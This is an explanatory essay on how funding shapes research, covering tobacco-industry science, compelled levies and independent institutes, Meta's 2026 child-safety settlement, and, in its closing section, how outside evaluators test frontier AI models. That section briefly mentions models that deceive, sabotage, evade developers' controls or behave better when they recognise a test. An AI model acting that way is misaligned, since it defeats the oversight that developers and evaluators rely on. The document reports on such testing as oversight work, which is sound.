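|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 31 | 75 |
| Concluded that passive smoking is not harmful | 29 (94%) | 10 (13%) |
| Concluded that it is harmful | 2 (6%) | 65 (87%) |

After adjusting for each article's quality, topic, year and peer review, the researchers found that only industry ties predicted its conclusion. The odds of finding no harm were 88 times as high for reviewers with ties as for those without. BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions* reported this as "88 times more likely", a common mistake that confuses odds with probability. Of the reviews by people with ties, 29 of 31 (94%) found no harm, compared with 10 of 75 (13%) of the others, so the share was about seven times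 as high. The estimate of 88 is also imprecise, with an interval from 16 to 477, because only two reviewers with ties found harm. But chance cannot plausibly explain such a large gap between the two groups.

About three-quarters of the reviews did not disclose their funding, so readers could rarely see the connection. Many reviews came from conferences. The industry sponsored six of the 11 symposia on passive smoking whose proceedings appeared between 1965 and 1993, and none of the 11 had peer review.

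Barnes and Bero could not tell whether the payments had changed anyone's mind or gone to people who already agreed with the tobacco companies. The same uncertainty applies to doctors who take drug company money.

### Funding scientists who already agree

In *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, the philosophers Holman and Bruner (2017) show that a company can mislead a whole field by funding researchers who already agree with it, even if everyone in the field is honest. They call this industrial selection, and their main example comes from medicine. In the late 1970s, cardiologists disagreed about how to test drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. Bernard Lown's group at Harvard treated only high-risk patients and counted deaths, which took years. Joel Morganroth and Roger Winkle counted irregular heartbeats, which took days or weeks and made the drugs look good.

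Drug companies funded Morganroth and Winkle. When Winkle found signs of deadly side effects and began testing the drugs more rigorously, the companies canceled his contracts. Morganroth, who had held the same views before the companies paid him, kept his funding, published prolifically, and chaired a conference on how the FDA should evaluate the drugs. His method became the usual one, even among researchers without company money. A large trial reported in 1989 that the drugs increased deaths, and the lowest estimates of the toll are in the tens of thousands.

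Holman and Bruner then built a computer model to check that this could happen without any unconscious bias. Its 20 researchers compare two treatments, update their beliefs rationally and share their data, but their methods differ, so some tend to overrate the worse treatment. A company pays those researchers to run more trials. They then produce more of the evidence, and newcomers are more likely to learn from them because they are productive. The more the company spends, the less often the community settles on the better treatment. The effect disappears if everyone uses equally accurate methods. Public funding can make the problem worse if the funder rewards the most productive researchers, since company money helped to make them productive.

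The tobacco council could have had the same effect by funding biologists who sincerely believed that heredity explained most cancer. Its files show that lawyers looked for friendly experts, but Holman and Bruner's model does not show how much this shifted opinion among scientists.

### Sharing only the convenient results

A company can also influence the public without paying for any research. Suppose that a kind of smoke really does raise the risk of a disease from 10% to 15%. Ten honest teams each compare 700 people who breathe it with 700 who do not. A study of that size has about an 80% chance of detecting the harm, so about two of the ten will miss it through bad luck. The results might look like this:

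| | Cases among those exposed | Cases among the others | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten studies | 1,050 of 7,000 | 700 of 7,000 | 50% |
| The two that missed the harm | 184 of 1,400 | 156 of 1,400 | 18%, which chance could explain |

Suppose the industry mails only those two studies to a legislator who thinks the smoke is equally likely to be harmful or harmless. If the smoke is harmful, a study has a 20% chance of missing the harm. If it is harmless, a study has about a 97.5% chance of correctly finding none. Two negative results therefore multiply the odds of harm by (0.20/0.975)², or about 0.04, and the legislator's belief in harm falls from 50% to 4%. Seeing all ten studies would have made the legislator virtually certain of harm. Every study was honest, and the legislator's only mistake was to assume that the two studies were a fair sample.

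Weatherall and colleagues simulated this process with larger groups. Their scientists tested a new treatment that worked slightly more often than the old one, while a propagandist passed only the discouraging results to policy makers. In many runs the scientists correctly became convinced that the new treatment was better, while the policy makers became almost certain that it was worse. Small studies helped the propagandist most. If the new treatment works 55% of the time and the old one 50%, the new one has a 26% chance of succeeding less than half the time in a study of ten patients, a 13% chance with 100 patients, and under a 0.1% chance with 1,000.

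Paying for more research did not always protect the policy makers from being misled. If they listened to a fixed number of scientists, adding scientists often gave the propagandist more misleading results to share. A propagandist who ran studies and published selectively did best by splitting the work into many tiny studies. Forwarding other people's results was often cheaper, and it was harder to dismiss as industry science. Journalists who reported one study from each side also slowed the policy makers' progress toward the truth, without meaning to mislead them.

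The simulations show that selective sharing can work, and the companies tried it. In 1954 their committee sent a pamphlet of favorable research to nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policy makers. But the simulations cannot measure how much selective sharing delayed action on smoking. Action may also have been slow because many doctors and legislators smoked and the companies made large political contributions.

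A British case from 1986 closely resembles the invented one. Peter Lee, a statistician who consulted for the tobacco industry, and his colleagues estimated that nonsmokers married to smokers had 1.1 times the lung cancer risk of other nonsmokers. But they had data on only 47 married patients with the disease, and the confidence interval ran from 0.5 to 2.4. *The Times* of London reported that passive smoking posed "no significant danger" and that the study had involved over 12,000 people. *Passive smoking*, an editorial by Peto and Doll (1986) in the journal that published the study, reported that the industry-funded Tobacco Advisory Council took up the story within three days. *Prof. Peto and Sir Richard Doll reply* (Peto and Doll, 1986) pointed out that Lee's own paper had also combined all the published studies and found an increase in risk of about 30%.

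### Research on other causes of disease

The industry also benefited from true findings about other hazards. Its committee supported Wilhelm Hueper of the National Cancer Institute, who produced convincing evidence that asbestos causes lung cancer. Weatherall and colleagues find no fault with his methods. His findings did not weaken the evidence that smoking also causes the disease, but the companies could use each new cause of lung cancer to suggest that scientists had been too quick to blame cigarettes.

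Other distraction research worked the same way. Philip Morris's laboratory in Cologne published a study suggesting that green tea was associated with lung cancer while withholding its findings on secondhand smoke. In 2005 the company funded an Israeli study of why young women start smoking. The study covered genes, environment and personality, but critics noted that it left out tobacco advertising. British American Tobacco used a liver disease charity in China to post studies on its website that favored the company's position on secondhand smoke, according to *“Efforts to Reprioritise the Agenda” in China*.

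A single project of this kind is hard to criticize, because asbestos was worth studying. The bias is in the choice of projects, and seeing it requires looking at the whole list.

### The case for accepting tobacco money

Some scientists argue that readers should judge research by its quality and not by who paid for it. Peer review can catch errors, readers can look harder when funding is disclosed, and the public may gain more from the research than the industry gains from good publicity. Hueper's work supports this view. The industry's criticism was sometimes valid too. In the early 1990s the US Environmental Protection Agency revised its report on secondhand smoke partly in response to that criticism. Bero considers the final version better, although the volume of industry comments probably delayed it.

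Refusing all company-funded results would also bias the evidence. In the example of the ten studies, leaving out the two that missed the harm would have made the smoke look more dangerous than it was. In 2003, for example, the *BMJ* published an analysis by James Enstrom and Geoffrey Kabat that found no clear link between passive smoking and deaths from lung cancer or heart disease. The paper disclosed that the Center for Indoor Air Research had paid for part of the work. *Effect of passive smoking on health*, an editorial in the same issue, treated the paper as a contribution to a continuing debate. Critics objected that the study had no truly unexposed group, since most people at the time breathed other people's smoke somewhere. In *Defending legitimate epidemiologic research*, Enstrom later accused his opponents of trying to suppress a legitimate finding. The objection about exposure is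 a good reason to give the paper less weight, and it would apply equally if a charity had paid for the work.

Disclosure often reveals too little, however. In 1995 Lee published a study of married women in Japan. It supported the industry's argument that research on passive smoking had counted some smokers as nonsmokers, which would make passive smoking look more dangerous than it was. He acknowledged money from "several companies of the tobacco industry" but did not mention that a tobacco law firm had managed the project and an industry scientist had supervised it. Ten years later, one of the Japanese researchers, who had kept the original data, reported that Lee's analysis left out data that did not support his conclusion.

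### Journal and university bans

Several journals decided they could not manage these problems case by case. The American Thoracic Society stopped accepting tobacco-funded work in 1995. PLoS Medicine's *A New Policy on Tobacco Papers* (2010) extended the ban to any paper by researchers with tobacco company support, even if the company had not paid for that study. The *BMJ*, *Thorax*, *Heart* and *Tobacco Control* followed in 2013, and the *European Journal of Public Health* in 2014. The same journals still publish trials paid for by drug companies, despite the bias in those trials, because doctors would otherwise lose most of the evidence about new medicines.

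Universities have been less consistent. Schools of medicine or public health at Harvard, Johns Hopkins and Emory have refused tobacco money. The charity Cancer Research UK will not fund research at a British university if that research might become associated with tobacco-funded work. But the University of Nottingham accepted money from British American Tobacco in 2002 for a center on corporate social responsibility. Bans also depend on honest disclosure. In 2008 it emerged that researchers at Weill Cornell Medical College had received tobacco money through a foundation with a neutral name and had published without mentioning the source.

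Tobacco companies have other places to publish. *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* (Braun, Klingelhöfer and colleagues, 2024) counted 575 articles with an author from a tobacco company in 2021, up from 158 in 2009. Most concerned chemistry, farming or toxicology. China's state tobacco company contributed to about 31% of the articles since 1900 and worked mainly with Chinese universities, so Western bans affect only part of this research.

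### E-cigarettes and heated tobacco

Much of the recent growth comes from products that companies present as safer than cigarettes. E-cigarettes heat a liquid that usually contains nicotine, and heated tobacco products warm tobacco without burning it. Philip Morris International and British American Tobacco each claim to employ more than 400 scientists and other specialists. Philip Morris International also created the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World to pay outside researchers.

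Conclusions still differ by funding. Charlotta Pisinger and colleagues reported in 2019 that about 95% of e-cigarette studies without a conflict of interest found potentially harmful effects or substances, compared with about 8% of those with tobacco industry ties. The gap does not prove that either group was wrong, because studies can address different questions. For example, e-cigarettes may be much less harmful than cigarettes but still more harmful than clean air.

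There is little independent trial evidence on heated tobacco. A 2022 Cochrane review found 11 randomized trials of its safety, all funded by tobacco companies. Smokers who switched had lower levels of several toxic chemicals in their bodies than those who kept smoking. But half the trials lasted about 13 weeks or less, too short to show whether switching prevents cancer, and none tested whether the products help people quit smoking. In 2020, the FDA let Philip Morris claim that switching completely to its IQOS device reduces exposure to harmful chemicals, but not that it reduces the risk of disease.

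Doctors have learned more about e-cigarettes from independent trials. In a publicly funded British trial of nearly 900 smokers, published in 2019, 18% of those given e-cigarettes had stopped smoking after a year, compared with 10% of those given nicotine patches, gum or similar products. Most of the e-cigarette users who had quit smoking were still vaping, so the trial could not show that they had become free of nicotine or how years of vaping would affect them.

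In the case of Juul, an American e-cigarette company, a journal and a regulator treated the same kind of research differently. In 2021 Juul paid more than $50,000 for a special issue of the *American Journal of Health Behavior* containing 11 studies it had funded, and three members of the editorial board resigned. The FDA, which must approve such products for sale, rejected Juul's application in 2022 because some of its toxicology data were insufficient or contradictory. Juul contested the decision, and the FDA reopened its review. In July 2025 it authorized the device and its tobacco and menthol refills, after judging that the benefit to adults who switched from cigarettes outweighed the risk to young people.

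## Levies, settlements and institutes that spend industry money

Journals that refuse tobacco-funded papers assume that a company's influence comes with its money. Governments and courts have tried to separate the two by taking money from an industry and letting someone else decide how to spend it. They have mostly used compelled funding, which companies must pay through a tax, fee or legal settlement. Companies have also voluntarily funded institutes that they do not control, or claim not to control.

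### California's cigarette tax

In November 1988 California voters passed Proposition 99, which raised the state's cigarette tax from 10 cents a pack to 35 cents. The tobacco industry had spent about $20 million opposing it. The measure set aside 20% of the new money for health education and 5% for research, and much of the rest went to medical care. The tax raised more than $500 million in its first full year, so the research share was more than $25 million.

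The University of California runs the research program, and scientists from outside the state judge the applications. The companies whose customers pay the tax have no part in choosing the studies. The program also supported researchers who were not hostile to the industry. James Enstrom, whose 2003 paper found no clear link between passive smoking and fatal disease, depended mainly on Proposition 99 money to follow his subjects until 1997. The industry's Center for Indoor Air Research took over the funding after the state program turned down his request for more.

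The effects of the education money are easier to measure. Caroline Fichtenberg and Stanton Glantz (2000) compared deaths from heart disease in California with those in the rest of the country. They estimated that the state's tobacco control program was associated with 33,300 fewer deaths than expected between 1989 and 1997. Glantz was a prominent campaigner against smoking, and other differences between California and the rest of the country could explain part of the gap. But the gap shrank after the state cut the program in 1992, as it should have if the program was working.

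State politicians threatened the research more than the companies did. In the mid-1990s the legislature and Governor Pete Wilson moved money from the research and education accounts into medical care for the poor. Health groups sued, the courts ruled the diversion illegal, and the state restored the money in 1996. The health groups had a legal basis for their suit because the measure voters passed set the percentage for each account.

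The tax also raises less money as it succeeds, because people who quit smoking stop paying it. It was fixed at 25 cents, and inflation has since cut its value by more than half. In 2016 voters passed Proposition 56, which added another $2 a pack, part of which funds the same research program.

### The 1998 settlement and its foundation

The Master Settlement Agreement ended the lawsuits that 46 states had brought against the largest cigarette companies. The companies agreed to pay the states about $206 billion over the first 25 years and to keep paying after that, in amounts that depend partly on how many cigarettes they sell.

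Most of this money went into state budgets, and the agreement did not require the states to spend any of it on tobacco control or research. North Carolina used part of its share to help tobacco growers. Several states sold investors the right to future payments for immediate cash. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, an advocacy group, estimated that in fiscal 2024 the states would collect about $25.9 billion from the settlement and tobacco taxes and spend $729 million of it, or 2.8%, on preventing smoking and helping people quit. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended spending $3.3 billion.

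The payments also gave the states an interest in the companies' financial health. In 2003 an Illinois judge ordered Philip Morris to post a $12 billion bond before it could appeal a verdict. The company warned that posting the bond might cause it to miss a payment to the states. Attorneys general from dozens of states asked the judge to lower the bond, and he did.

The agreement also created a foundation, now called Truth Initiative, with money that state legislatures could not divert. The companies paid it $250 million over ten years, plus $1.45 billion over five years for public education. Associations of attorneys general, governors and state legislators each named two directors, those six chose the other five, and the companies had no seats on the board.

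The foundation spent heavily on "truth", an advertising campaign that told teenagers how tobacco companies had deceived their customers. Matthew Farrelly and colleagues (2005) found that smoking among American students fell from 25.3% to 18.0% between 1999 and 2002, and attributed about 22% of the fall, or 1.6 percentage points, to the campaign. They compared areas with more and less exposure to the advertisements, so the estimate depends on how well they accounted for other differences between those areas, such as cigarette prices. The foundation also gave the University of California, San Francisco, $15 million in 2001 for its archive of tobacco industry documents.

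Two clauses in the agreement limited the foundation. After 2003 the companies had to keep paying for public education only if the manufacturers that had joined the settlement held at least 99.05% of the market. Their share fell below that as smaller companies outside the settlement took sales, and the payments stopped. The foundation continued with a smaller campaign, funded by the investments it had built up. The agreement also banned advertisements that personally attacked or vilified a company. Lorillard, a cigarette maker, used this clause to threaten the foundation's funding over a radio advertisement in which a dog walker offers to sell the company dog urine, because urine and cigarettes both contain urea. The Delaware Supreme Court sided with the foundation in 2006, after more than four years of dispute.

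### The flight attendants' institute

In 1991 a group of flight attendants who had never smoked sued the tobacco companies in Florida, on behalf of about 60,000 colleagues, over their exposure to smoke in airline cabins. The companies settled in 1997 for $300 million, which paid for the new Flight Attendant Medical Research Institute. The attendants received nothing directly, but they kept the right to sue individually. The companies agreed to bear the burden in those cases of proving that secondhand smoke cannot cause lung cancer and certain other diseases.

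Flight attendants sat on the institute's board alongside doctors, and scientists reviewed the grant applications. The grants supported research centers at several universities and young scientists studying smoke. One group it supported tested the lungs of 61 attendants who had never smoked but had flown before the ban. They had normal results on the most common breathing tests, but about half had an abnormally low ability to move gas from the lungs into the blood. The study was small, and attendants worried about their lungs may have been more likely to volunteer.

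The plaintiffs had claimed that secondhand smoke made them ill, and they then helped to govern the institute that would study it. This could bias its choice of research questions in the opposite direction from the tobacco companies' bias. Outside review reduces that risk but does not remove it, because reviewers can judge only the proposals they receive. The institute had a fixed sum and no new income from cigarette sales, so it could plan for years without depending on a legislature for money, but it could not last indefinitely.

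### Tobacco user fees and the PATH study

The 2009 law that gave the FDA authority over tobacco also made the industry pay fees that cover the whole budget of the FDA's Center for Tobacco Products. Congress set the total, which rose from $85 million in 2009 to $712 million in 2019 and has stayed there. Unlike the drug industry's fees, which must be renewed every five years, the tobacco fees are permanent.

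A fixed total protects the FDA's income when people smoke less, because the remaining sales carry a higher charge, but it doesn't protect against inflation. The center would need roughly $900 million in 2026 to buy what $712 million bought in 2019. The law also lists the kinds of product that are charged. These include cigarettes, cigars and snuff, but not e-cigarettes, which were new in 2009, so cigarette smokers pay for much of the research on vaping.

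The largest research project funded by the fees is the Population Assessment of Tobacco and Health (PATH). The FDA and the National Institute on Drug Abuse choose the questions, the research company Westat runs the interviews, and an archive at the University of Michigan distributes the data. The first round, in 2013 and 2014, covered 45,971 people aged 12 and older. Interviewers return to the same people, and many adults also give urine and blood samples, so researchers can see what happens when someone switches products.

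Using the samples, Maciej Goniewicz and colleagues (2018) found that people who used only e-cigarettes had much lower levels of many toxic chemicals than smokers did. People who used both products did not have lower levels. Kaitlyn Berry and colleagues (2019) found that young people who had started with e-cigarettes had about four times the odds of later trying cigarettes as those who had used no tobacco. The first result helps the industry's case for e-cigarettes and the second hurts it, though the second does not prove that vaping leads to smoking, because teenagers who take one risk often take others.

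Anyone can download a version of the data with identifying details removed. Scientists at tobacco companies have published their own analyses of it, which critics can check against the same files. Critics could not check Victor DeNoble's results this way, because Philip Morris kept the only copy.

The fees kept industry from controlling the research but did not protect it from the government. When the health department dismissed thousands of employees in April 2025, it removed the director of the Center for Tobacco Products and many of the center's staff, although their salaries cost taxpayers nothing. It also closed the CDC's Office on Smoking and Health, which had worked with the FDA on a yearly survey of tobacco use among students. The administration's budget request for 2026 proposed merging the National Institute on Drug Abuse into a larger institute. The drug abuse institute is part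 of the National Institutes of Health, so the budget cut proposed for 2027 could affect it too. A study like PATH is especially vulnerable to such changes, because researchers who miss a round of interviews cannot conduct it later.

### Levies that pay for medical research

A 2003 Italian law requires drug companies to pay a levy of 5% of what they spend on promoting drugs to doctors, excluding sales representatives' salaries. Half of the money helps patients get drugs for rare diseases, and the other half funds independent research and drug information. Because the levy is based on promotion, which distorts doctors' knowledge, companies that market more heavily also pay more for research they don't control.

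The Italian Medicines Agency runs the program. It chooses the broad topics, such as comparisons between existing drugs, and panels that include foreign experts score the proposals. At first only public and nonprofit institutions could apply. The first three yearly calls funded about 150 studies, including a trial of whether women with breast cancer could take trastuzumab for nine weeks instead of a year. The manufacturer had little reason to test the shorter treatment. The levy guaranteed the money but did not oblige the agency to spend it promptly, and later calls were less regular, with gaps of several years.

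American health insurers and employers that insure their own staff pay a fee that supports the Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute (PCORI). For plan years ending between October 2024 and September 2025, the fee was $3.47 for each person covered. PCORI receives most of its trust fund, and the health department gets a fifth of it for related work.

Insurers can benefit from the results, but they do not control which studies PCORI funds. The head of the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, appoints most of PCORI's board, and the law reserves seats for patients, doctors, insurers and manufacturers. Drug and device companies are therefore represented on the board without paying the fee, but they hold only a minority of the votes.

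Congress also barred PCORI from setting a threshold for how much a year of healthy life is worth, because it feared that the government would use the research to deny care. PCORI can compare how well two drugs work but cannot declare one too expensive for its benefit. Critics complained that in its early years PCORI spent too little on direct comparisons of treatments and too much on research methods and networks. In 2019 Congress renewed the fee for ten years, which is long enough for most trials to finish.

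### The Health Effects Institute

Carmakers and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) founded the Health Effects Institute in 1980 because neither trusted the other's research on exhaust. The EPA needed evidence for its pollution limits, and the companies expected to challenge whatever the agency produced. Each side agreed to pay half of the core budget, which has been roughly $10 million a year. Companies that sell vehicles and engines in the United States share the industry's half. The first chairman, Archibald Cox, had been the Watergate special prosecutor and had no reason to favor either side.

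Two committees of outside scientists divide the work. The research committee chooses topics, invites proposals, selects the investigators and follows their progress. The review committee examines the final report. Its members had no part in choosing or overseeing the study, so they have no stake in its success. The institute publishes the report with the reviewers' commentary, whatever the results. The sponsors can comment on the research plan, but they cannot choose the investigators or stop a report. The institute makes no policy recommendations, so neither sponsor can accuse it of lobbying.

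The institute faced its hardest test over Harvard's Six Cities study. Douglas Dockery and colleagues (1993) followed 8,111 adults in six American cities for 14 to 16 years. After adjusting for smoking and other differences, they found that people in the most polluted city died at 1.26 times the rate of those in the cleanest (95% interval 1.08 to 1.47). A larger study using American Cancer Society data found a ratio of 1.17. In 1997 the EPA relied on both studies when it set its first limit on fine particles, which are small enough to reach deep into the lungs.

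Some members of Congress and companies that would have to pay for cleaner air demanded the raw data. Harvard had promised the participants confidentiality, so the researchers asked the Health Effects Institute to organize an independent reanalysis and opened the data to a team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa.

Krewski's team checked samples of the data against the original questionnaires and death certificates and found few errors. When it repeated the original calculations, it got ratios of 1.28 for Six Cities and 1.18 for the larger study. The team then tried other statistical models and added variables the first researchers had left out, such as local income and weather. Most of these changes barely affected the link between fine particles and deaths.

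The reanalysis complicated the original account. The association between particles and deaths was stronger among people with less education. In the larger study, sulfur dioxide, a gas from burning coal and oil, was also linked to deaths, and allowing for it weakened the association with particles. The institute published these results in 2000, with an assessment by a special panel of reviewers. The reanalysis largely answered the charge that Harvard's findings came from bad data or a convenient choice of model, but it did not prove that particles cause the deaths, because it could not correct for factors that nobody had measured.

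This approach let critics test the results without making patients' records public, though it took about three years and covered only two studies. Some critics still wanted the raw data. In 2018 the EPA proposed to stop relying on studies whose underlying data were not public, which could have excluded Six Cities. The agency issued a version of the rule in January 2021, which a federal court threw out within weeks.

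Carmakers did not always accept such constraints. In 2007 Volkswagen, BMW, Daimler and the supplier Bosch set up a research group in Germany with no public funder. In 2014 the group paid a laboratory in New Mexico to expose ten monkeys to exhaust from a diesel Volkswagen Beetle, hoping to show that modern diesel engines were clean. The Beetle contained Volkswagen's cheating software, so the experiment could not have shown what drivers and pedestrians breathed. The laboratory never published the results, and the group closed in 2017.

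### The Foundation for a Smoke-Free World

Philip Morris International announced in 2017 that it would give about $80 million a year for 12 years to a new Foundation for a Smoke-Free World. Derek Yach, a former World Health Organization (WHO) official who had helped write the international treaty on tobacco control, became its president. The foundation's stated aim was to end smoking, and it described itself in its rules as independent of the company. The WHO urged governments not to work with it, and the deans of 17 American and Canadian public health schools refused its money.

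The foundation's spending in its first full year supported its critics. Tess Legg and colleagues at the University of Bath reported from its 2018 tax return that it spent $6.5 million on research grants and $7.6 million on communications. Legg's group then collected public documents on the foundation's research from 2017 to 2021. Grundy's *Industry influences on science and policy* draws on that work to explain how money from one source shaped the results even though it passed through a separate organization. The foundation concentrated on new products as the way to end smoking, which suited a company that sells heated tobacco. Its grant holders often published their own reports or posted papers before peer review. Some of their work also appeared in journals that ban tobacco-funded research, because the money had come through the foundation.

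Legg's group opposes tobacco industry involvement in research. The foundation's interest in new products had a scientific basis, since smokers who switch to them inhale fewer toxic chemicals. But a foundation that wanted to end smoking would also have studied taxes and advertising bans, which would reduce its sponsor's sales.

| | Health Effects Institute | Foundation for a Smoke-Free World, 2017–2023 |
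|---|---|---|
| Who paid | EPA and vehicle and engine makers, half each | Philip Morris International |
| Who chose the studies | Committee of outside scientists | The foundation, within a purpose agreed with the company |
| Who judged the results | Separate committee that had not chosen the study | Journal reviewers, or nobody |
| Publication | Every final report, with a commentary | Journals, preprints and the foundation's own reports |
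| Loss if the company left | A part of industry's half | Nearly all income |

Grundy concludes that a body cannot be independent if its only funder has a commercial interest in the results, particularly without outside oversight. The Health Effects Institute probably benefits most from having funders with opposed interests, because each side would notice if the institute began to favor the other. Its separate review committee adds protection against the institute's own mistakes. Adding more cigarette companies as funders of the foundation would not have helped, since the Council for Tobacco Research had several sponsors that all wanted the same answer.

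Philip Morris International later reduced its pledge, then ended the arrangement in 2023 with a final payment of $122.5 million. The foundation changed its name to Global Action to End Smoking in 2024 and says it no longer accepts tobacco industry money. The foundation is freer than before because the company can't threaten to withhold money it has already paid, but that money still came from the company.

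### Meta's settlement with the states

In August 2026 Meta settled claims that it had designed Facebook and Instagram to be addictive to children and hidden the risks. It denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing. Axios' *Texas gets $1 billion in landmark Meta settlement* (2026) notes that people have compared the national deal with the 1990s tobacco settlement. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers approved the deal on August 26, the day the parties announced it, ending a trial that was in its second week before an advisory jury. Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* reports that she first questioned the lawyers about its details.

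Published totals for Meta's settlement with the states differ depending on whether they include conditional payments and a separate agreement with Texas. According to Hunton's *Court Approves Meta Settlement With 29 States Over Alleged Harms*, a law firm's summary, Meta expects to pay about $12.2 billion over ten years, and up to $17.1 billion if certain conditions are met. The Texas agreement, for more than $1 billion, brings the maximum to about $18 billion. The Korea Times' *Meta reaches $17 bil. settlement with states in landmark trial* gives Meta's 2025 revenue as $201 billion, so $12.2 billion over ten years is about two days' revenue a year.

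Meta will pay the states the conditional portion, about $5 billion, only if YouTube and TikTok adopt similar limits for teenagers, including a one-hour daily limit, and make matching payments. The states therefore have a financial incentive to bring those companies into the deal. The tobacco companies' payments to their foundation also depended on competitors, but those payments stopped when rivals grew.

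An independent auditor, chosen jointly by Meta and a committee of states, will check whether Meta keeps its promises. According to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026), the auditor will have access to relevant company data, systems, records and staff, except for material covered by legal privilege. The auditor reports to a bipartisan committee of state attorneys general and publishes summaries, and the courts can enforce the terms. This gives an outsider access to the data and a part in judging results, but it does not let outside scientists choose their own questions, and Meta will itself develop and test the model that identifies users under 13. The exception for privileged material could matter a great deal, because tobacco companies used lawyers to shield research. Law360 reports that the judge raised concerns about Meta's handling of privilege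 in this case.

It is less clear what independent research will receive. NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026) lists youth mental health, after-school programs and crisis services among the uses of the money. Bracy's *Meta, US attorneys general reach multibillion dollar settlement* reports that Meta has also announced an independent research foundation, with which it will share data from users who consent. Hunton's list of Meta's obligations under the judgment does not include the foundation. If the foundation rests only on Meta's promise, the company could decide how much money and data to provide, and could stop providing them.

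Even with generous access to data from teenagers who consent, researchers could see too few heavy users. Suppose that 200 of every 1,000 teenagers use Instagram heavily, and that 10% of them agree to share their data, compared with 40% of the other 800. Researchers would receive data on 20 heavy users and 320 others. Heavy users would make up about 6% of the sample instead of 20%, and the teenagers most likely to be harmed would be the hardest to study. Researchers could partly correct for this if Meta also gave them totals for all its users, which would not require identifying anyone.

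## Who does AI safety research and testing now

Meta's settlement will bring an auditor into the company under court supervision. Frontier developers mostly admit outsiders on terms they negotiate themselves, and they still run most of the tests on their own models. The table shows who did each job in late 2026.

| Job | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Choosing the question | Developers, under safety policies they wrote; outside evaluators, within the access they have |
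| Paying | Developers for their own tests and some outside ones; donors and taxpayers for others |
| Running the study | Developers' staff; outside evaluators for some tests |
| Holding the data | Developers |
| Judging the result | Developers, who decide whether to release a model; evaluators, who can publish an opinion |
| Publishing | Developers, in system cards; evaluators, often with parts removed |

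### What system cards contain

Before releasing a major model, a developer typically tests whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computers, whether it can do AI research by itself, and whether it deceives people or evades the developer's controls. The developer reports the results in a system card.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) found that system cards often leave out basic details, and proposed a checklist for chemical and biological tests. A system card should give the number of questions, the exact version of the model, the safeguards that were on, and the scores of human experts. Without the number of questions, a reader can't tell how precise a score is. Suppose a model scores 60% on a virology test and experts score 70%. With 50 questions, the 95% interval for the model runs from about 46% to 74%, so the model may be as good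 as the experts. With 1,000 questions, the interval is 57% to 63%, and the model is clearly worse.

Safeguards affect test scores because a model that refuses to answer scores low even if it knows the answer. Developers also sometimes change public tests. For o3, OpenAI turned a multiple-choice test of laboratory knowledge into open-ended questions. This made the test harder and more realistic, but outsiders can interpret the score only if they know exactly what changed.

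Developers have a good reason to leave some details out of a system card, since a full account of a weapons test could help an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that a developer show the details to a third party, such as a government institute, and include its statement in the card. Several of these researchers work for METR or SecureBio, nonprofits that do this kind of review.

### Outside tests before release

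Organizations other than the developer, called third-party evaluators, test some models before release. OpenAI has supported such tests since GPT-4. It reported in a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, that it gave early versions of o3 to METR, Apollo Research, Pattern Labs and the British and American government institutes. OpenAI includes their findings in system cards "where possible and relevant", so it decides which findings appear there.

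METR measures how long and complex a task a model can complete, and investigates whether models might act against their developers. It takes no payment for this work, although companies give it access to their models and free use of them, according to its *Featured Research*. Apollo Research, which specializes in studying deception by AI models, tested GPT-5.6 Sol for strategic deception and sabotage in July 2026, according to its *Scheming research*.

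The UK AI Security Institute is a publicly funded part of the British government, so developers do not pay for its tests. It has no legal power to demand early access to models and depends on developers to grant it. It has published some results itself, including late 2024 tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 that it ran with its American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI still tests some models. When Anthropic and OpenAI were promising to choose their own evaluators, Conrad Stosz, who used to lead CAISI, pointed out in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* that they were not asking for more oversight from the agency.

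Testing a finished model has limits even if the evaluator is completely independent. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that a model can do harm inside the company long before release. The danger also depends on how the company monitors its models, which a test of the model alone cannot show. And a model that recognizes a test may behave better than usual.

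### Evaluators inside the companies

Evaluators had already started to review developers' evidence as well as their models. In 2025 Anthropic gave METR internal documents, written answers and staff interviews to help it review a report on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models. Early in 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

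These reviews can be critical. Anthropic concluded that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automating research and development. In its original review, published that May, METR (2026) did not think Anthropic's report adequately supported this conclusion. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the models.

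On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report published by NDTV, says that both companies then sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic became more flexible during the talks. The table gives some of the terms the companies agreed to.

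| Evaluator and developer | What it may see | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Roughly the same internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, but no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Its findings, without approval; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can criticize publicly |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Material for reviewing one chapter of a risk report, on chemical and biological weapons | Only what Anthropic approves |
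| Apollo at OpenAI | Code, data and training results for agreed models, periods and claims; staff whom OpenAI authorizes | Two reports; OpenAI can ask to remove confidential evidence, but not because a finding is unfavorable |

METR has six people at Anthropic. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station inspectors inside the largest banks. But a bank cannot choose its inspectors or ask them to leave.

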